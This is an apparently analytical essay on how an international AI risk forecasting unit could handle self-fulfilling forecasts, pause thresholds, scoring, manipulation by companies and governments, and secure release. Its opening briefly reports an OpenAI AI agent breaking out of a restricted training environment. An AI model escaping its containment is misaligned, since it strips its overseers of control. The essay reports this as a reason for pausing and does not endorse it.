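Leading companies have recently accepted delays of about this length voluntarily. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a restricted training environment. Constantin reports that the company says it paused "at a real competitive cost". In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Developers would lose less ground if a pause bound all the leading ones at once, because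 no rival could use the month to catch up.

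## Forecasts that change what they predict

Companies and governments would read an AI forecasting unit's work and act on it, which can change the outcome it predicts. A forecast is self-defeating if people's reactions make the event less likely, and self-fulfilling if they make it more likely. States that pause AI work when the forecast probability of an event reaches 10%, for example, are trying to prevent that event. Weather forecasters rarely have this problem, because predicting rain doesn't affect whether it falls.

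### A warning and a race

A recent warning about encryption may help prevent the harm it warns of. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government, which called for a faster move to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. If governments and banks switch in time, no major attack will follow, and people may later say that the companies exaggerated.

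An official forecast that AGI is near could make it arrive sooner. Suppose the unit announced a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. American officials might fund larger training runs for fear that China would get there first, and Chinese officials might do the same for fear of the United States.

Some evidence suggests that expecting AGI soon encourages racing. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that such expectations also help justify projects like Stargate, a $500 billion American plan for AI infrastructure. But *Against racing to AGI* doubts that a race had begun by 2025. Companies also have commercial reasons to invest, so nobody knows how much of the spending the forecasts caused.

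Moore's law is a clearer case. It began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry then planned around it, and firms expected to fall behind if they did not keep pace. Sarma and colleagues report that Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". They add that a shared timeline can be helpful, for instance in coordinating safety research.

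The effect of a forecast also depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and savers who join a bank run are trackers. Rival powers developing AI would probably be trackers, each speeding up if it expected the other to. In Palacio-Vera's model, trackers who fully believe a forecast can make it come true, even if nobody could have predicted their behaviour beforehand. An official forecast of an AI race could therefore start one, though a credible forecast of restraint might help prevent it.

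### How a public forecast can still be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to them. For example, farmers who read that wheat will be cheap may plant less, which raises the price. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election forecasts the same year.

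*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the argument with a reaction function, R. If a forecaster publishes the figure p, R(p) is the outcome after people react to it. A public forecast is correct if R(p) = p, and such a value of p is called a fixed point.

Suppose the event is an AI-assisted attack that cuts off a major city's electricity next year. If nobody expects an attack, its chance is 60%. For every ten points in the published forecast, states take precautions that lower the actual chance by five points. If the published forecast is p, the actual chance is therefore R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

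| Published forecast | Actual chance after states react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% |

The fixed point satisfies p = 0.6 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. A forecast of 60% would be correct if the unit kept it private but far too high if the unit published it. The correct forecast to publish would be 40%.

The argument requires the reaction to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the actual chance jump. The reaction can be drawn on a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the actual chance up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The line for R starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

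The proof doesn't give the unit a way to find the correct forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that a forecaster would have to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If states reacted only half as strongly as the unit assumed, a published forecast of 40% would leave the actual chance at 50%, and the correct forecast would be 48%. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think continuous reactions are rare in social life.

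A self-fulfilling forecast can have more than one correct value. If the unit gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, governments may stay calm, and 20% may be right. If it says 80%, they may race to build it, and 80% may be right. Both forecasts would then have an expected Brier score of 0.16, so the unit could not choose between them on accuracy alone.

### A pause at a set probability

A rule that pauses AI development when the forecast reaches a set probability breaks the continuity condition. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe next year is 12% if work continues and 3% if it pauses, and a treaty requires a pause when the published forecast reaches 10%. The unit cannot publish a correct figure, because any forecast of 10% or more triggers the pause and lowers the chance to 3%, while any lower forecast lets work continue and leaves the chance at 12%.

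The forecast with the smallest error is just under 10%, because work then continues and the forecast is only about two points too low. A unit that cared only about accuracy would therefore choose that figure, which would prevent the pause.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can be calibrated even when reactions change abruptly, by choosing at random between forecasts. In this example, the unit could publish 10% two times in nine and a figure just below 10% the rest of the time. Over many such cases, the catastrophe would happen about 10% of the time, as forecast. But whether developers paused would be random, and someone who knew only that the forecast was about 10% could not tell whether the real danger was 3% or 12%. Perdomo also proves that well-calibrated forecasts of this kind can explain none of the variation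 in outcomes.

States could instead tighten limits gradually. If restrictions began at a forecast of 5%, became a full pause at 15% and reduced the danger in proportion to their strictness, a forecast of about 8.7% would be correct.

A better solution is to base the pause on a forecast of what would happen without one. The unit would publish both figures, 12% without a pause and 3% with one, and starting the pause would not make either wrong. Abaluck's proposed rule works roughly this way, since its AI forecasters estimate the risk if developers carry on as planned.

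### Scoring events that states prevented

A successful warning can damage a forecaster's record. If the unit gives an attack a 60% chance, states act on the warning and no attack occurs, the unit's Brier score is 0.36, where lower is better. A commentator who said 10% scores 0.01, even if the danger was real. After several prevented attacks, a finance minister could use the unit's record to argue for cutting its budget.

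One remedy is to forecast what will happen if nobody takes new action. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has long made budget projections for the US Congress that, by law, leave out future changes in legislation. After each year ends, it adjusts the old projection for the estimated effects of laws passed after the projection was made, then measures the remaining error.

Tariffs made this difficult in 2025. In January CBO projected customs revenue of $76 billion for the fiscal year, assuming existing tariffs would continue. The Trump administration raised them, and revenue came to $195 billion. CBO (2026) adjusts for new laws but usually counts changes in administrative policy as its own errors, because their effects can be hard to isolate. By that convention, its January projection of the deficit was wrong by $101 billion, but by only $13 billion if customs duties are excluded.

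CBO could count the money that the tariffs raised. An AI unit would find it much harder to tell whether a new security rule had prevented an attack. The unit could cancel the question whenever states acted, but this would distort its record. Suppose it gives 100 separate possible attacks a 30% chance each, and is right on average. States have their own intelligence and act on the 40 most dangerous cases, where the real chance is 45%. In the other 60 the real chance is 20%, so about 12 attacks happen, while the unit's forecasts implied 18. Scored only on those 60 cases, the unit would seem to have exaggerated the danger by half.

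Forecasts that assume no new action can also mislead readers. NTU, an American taxpayers' campaign group, argues that CBO's projections are too low for spending and too high for revenue because they assume current law will stay the same, when Congress often changes it. Similarly, an AI forecast that assumed no response would probably overstate the danger, since companies and governments usually respond. The unit should therefore publish a second forecast that allows for likely responses, which it could score regardless of what states did.

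Intermediate indicators are easier to score. For the attack on a city's electricity, the unit could forecast whether an AI system will be able to break into a copy of a power company's control software by June, and how many real attempts companies will report by December. If AI systems gain the ability and attempts rise but none succeeds, the warning was probably sound and the defences probably worked. But the indicators don't test the unit's judgement of how often attempts would have succeeded without those defences. States' reactions can also change the indicators, such as by discouraging attempts.

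Independent reviewers could examine that judgement by reading the original forecast and its reasons, then looking for places where nobody acted. If ten countries strengthened their power grids and three did not, attacks in the three would be some evidence of what the others had avoided. Reviewers would have to allow for other differences between the countries, and for the possibility that attackers had moved to easier targets.

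Forecasters can use such reviews to explain away any failure by claiming that their warning worked. To prevent this, the unit should write down beforehand what evidence would support that claim. Some reviewers could also judge the reasoning without knowing the outcome. Reviews will still be less objective than scores, so the unit should use them mainly for important warnings that led to action, and rely on ordinary scores for everything else.

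### Trying to move the forecast

If a forecast can trigger restrictions, companies will have reasons to influence it. There is evidence that they already try to influence how capable their models look. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard but released a substantially different version. Sarma and colleagues cite both episodes as reasons for greater transparency and independence in testing.

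In those cases the companies stood to gain from high scores. Under a capability limit they would gain from low scores, and some would probably withhold data or time releases to get them. For instance, a company could hold back its best model until the unit had published its yearly forecast, which would then start from too low a figure. Inspectors could prevent this by measuring unreleased models on dates that companies can't predict.

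Governments appear to have pressed for convenient economic forecasts in the IMF's large loan programmes, and they would probably do the same with AI forecasts. A country with a leading AI company might want a low estimate of risk to avoid restrictions, while a country trying to catch up might want a high one to slow the leader. An official seeking a bigger research budget might want an early date for AGI. These are inferences from incentives, because no international AI forecast yet exists for governments to influence.

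Well-meaning forecasters could also be tempted to exaggerate. In the electricity example, publishing 80% instead of 40% would cut the actual chance of an attack from 40% to 20%. But states would eventually notice that attacks were much rarer than forecast, and would react less strongly.

A forecaster who wanted only a good score could do more harm. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) examines how experts could use predictions to manipulate events. In one of its models, the actual chance of an event moves part of the way towards the published forecast. Suppose the chance starts at 60% and moves halfway to the forecast. An honest forecast of 60% leaves the chance unchanged and has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80% and has an expected score of 0.20, which is better. Normally, honesty gives the best expected score, but here the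 forecaster does better by exaggerating and making the event more likely.

The unit should therefore not tie pay or promotion to scores on questions that its forecasts could strongly influence. It could still reward accuracy on questions it has little influence over, such as next month's result on a particular test.

### Forecasts that move markets

An AI scenario can apparently affect share prices even if it gives no probability. On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional memo dated June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the memo frightened markets. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that advertised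 jobs for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier.

The S&P 500 fell 1% on the Monday, and software and cybersecurity shares were among the worst hit. But President Trump had also just increased tariffs, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says the story "may have" been a partial cause. Investors would probably take an official forecast based on secret inspection data more seriously than the story, and anyone who saw the forecast early could make money from it.

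### How crop forecasters keep a secret until noon

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has long had to guard against early access, because its crop forecasts affect the prices of maize, wheat and soya. For its most sensitive reports it uses a procedure called lock-up, which NASS's *Questions and Answers about Statistical Reporting Procedures* describes. (NASS is the department's statistics service.)

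1. Field offices send their estimates to headquarters in encrypted form.
2. Before staff decrypt them, guards secure the work area. They lock the doors, seal the window shades, and cut off telephones and the internet.
3. Staff leave their mobile phones outside, and nobody who has entered may leave until the report is public.
4. The Secretary of Agriculture enters just before the release and signs the report before hearing the details. Staff do not change the report after briefing the Secretary.
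5. The public gets the report at a time announced in advance.

Having a politician sign before seeing the figures is a simple way to prevent bargaining over them, and an AI forecasting unit could do the same. The head of the monitoring body would confirm that staff had followed the procedure before seeing the forecast.

Lock-up used to let six news services read the reports about 90 minutes before the noon release, although they could not send anything out until noon. USDA needed about two seconds to post a report for the public (USDA, 2018), while the news services had faster lines and advertised high-speed feeds to paying clients. The department found evidence of trades worth millions of dollars in the first one or two seconds after noon, and inferred that some traders were paying for a head start. In August 2018 it ended the media's early access, which had lasted 113 years, according to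 *USDA Ends Report Access for Media* (2018), published by DTN, one of the six services that lost access.

An AI unit could not copy lock-up completely, because its forecasts might take weeks and use inspection results that other staff had already seen. It could lock up only the last stage, when forecasters submit and combine their probabilities. It would also have to secure its website, as the OBR's early release showed. NASS staff who reveal a farmer's confidential data can face five years in prison and a $250,000 fine under American law. An international body could dismiss someone who leaked a forecast, but would need member states to prosecute them.

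### Open, delayed or confidential

Under a lock-up, a forecast stays secret until it is released to everyone at the same time. This gives nobody a head start and lets outsiders score the forecasts, but rivals and attackers can read them too. For example, a forecast that AI systems will soon be able to break a particular security method could help criminals find weaknesses to exploit.

Delayed release gives defenders time. In the encryption case, Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods. But partial secrecy also causes problems. The government issued its own warning on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The delay also let one government learn of the weaknesses before most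 others, which an international unit could hardly justify to its members.

A third option is to brief officials in confidence. Twice a year the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which represents central banks and financial regulators, assess unlikely but very damaging risks to the world economy and present the findings to senior officials, according to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023). Officials may get franker advice in private, and a private warning about weak banks is less likely to start a bank run. But officials can still change the outcome by reacting to a confidential forecast, and outsiders can't check its accuracy if the unit never publishes it.

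The strongest objection to secret forecasts is that they benefit whoever has access. A government that learned six months early of a coming advance could buy chips before the price rose, or tell its companies to hurry. Most countries would have no way to know. One could reply that a confidential forecast would add little to the advantage the United States and China already have. But this is also a good reason to publish, because other countries would gain most from a public forecast.

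The unit should therefore publish its forecasts by default, on fixed dates and to everyone at once. It could hold back details that would help an attacker, but it should set a date for releasing them. It should also give its outside evaluator a sealed copy of the full forecast, which the evaluator could score later. A probability alone will rarely help an attacker much, so the unit can often publish the number and delay only the technical reasons.

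When a forecast warns of an urgent danger, the unit should not wait for the scheduled date. It should tell every member state at the same moment and publish the forecast within days, before people start relying on leaks and rumours instead.
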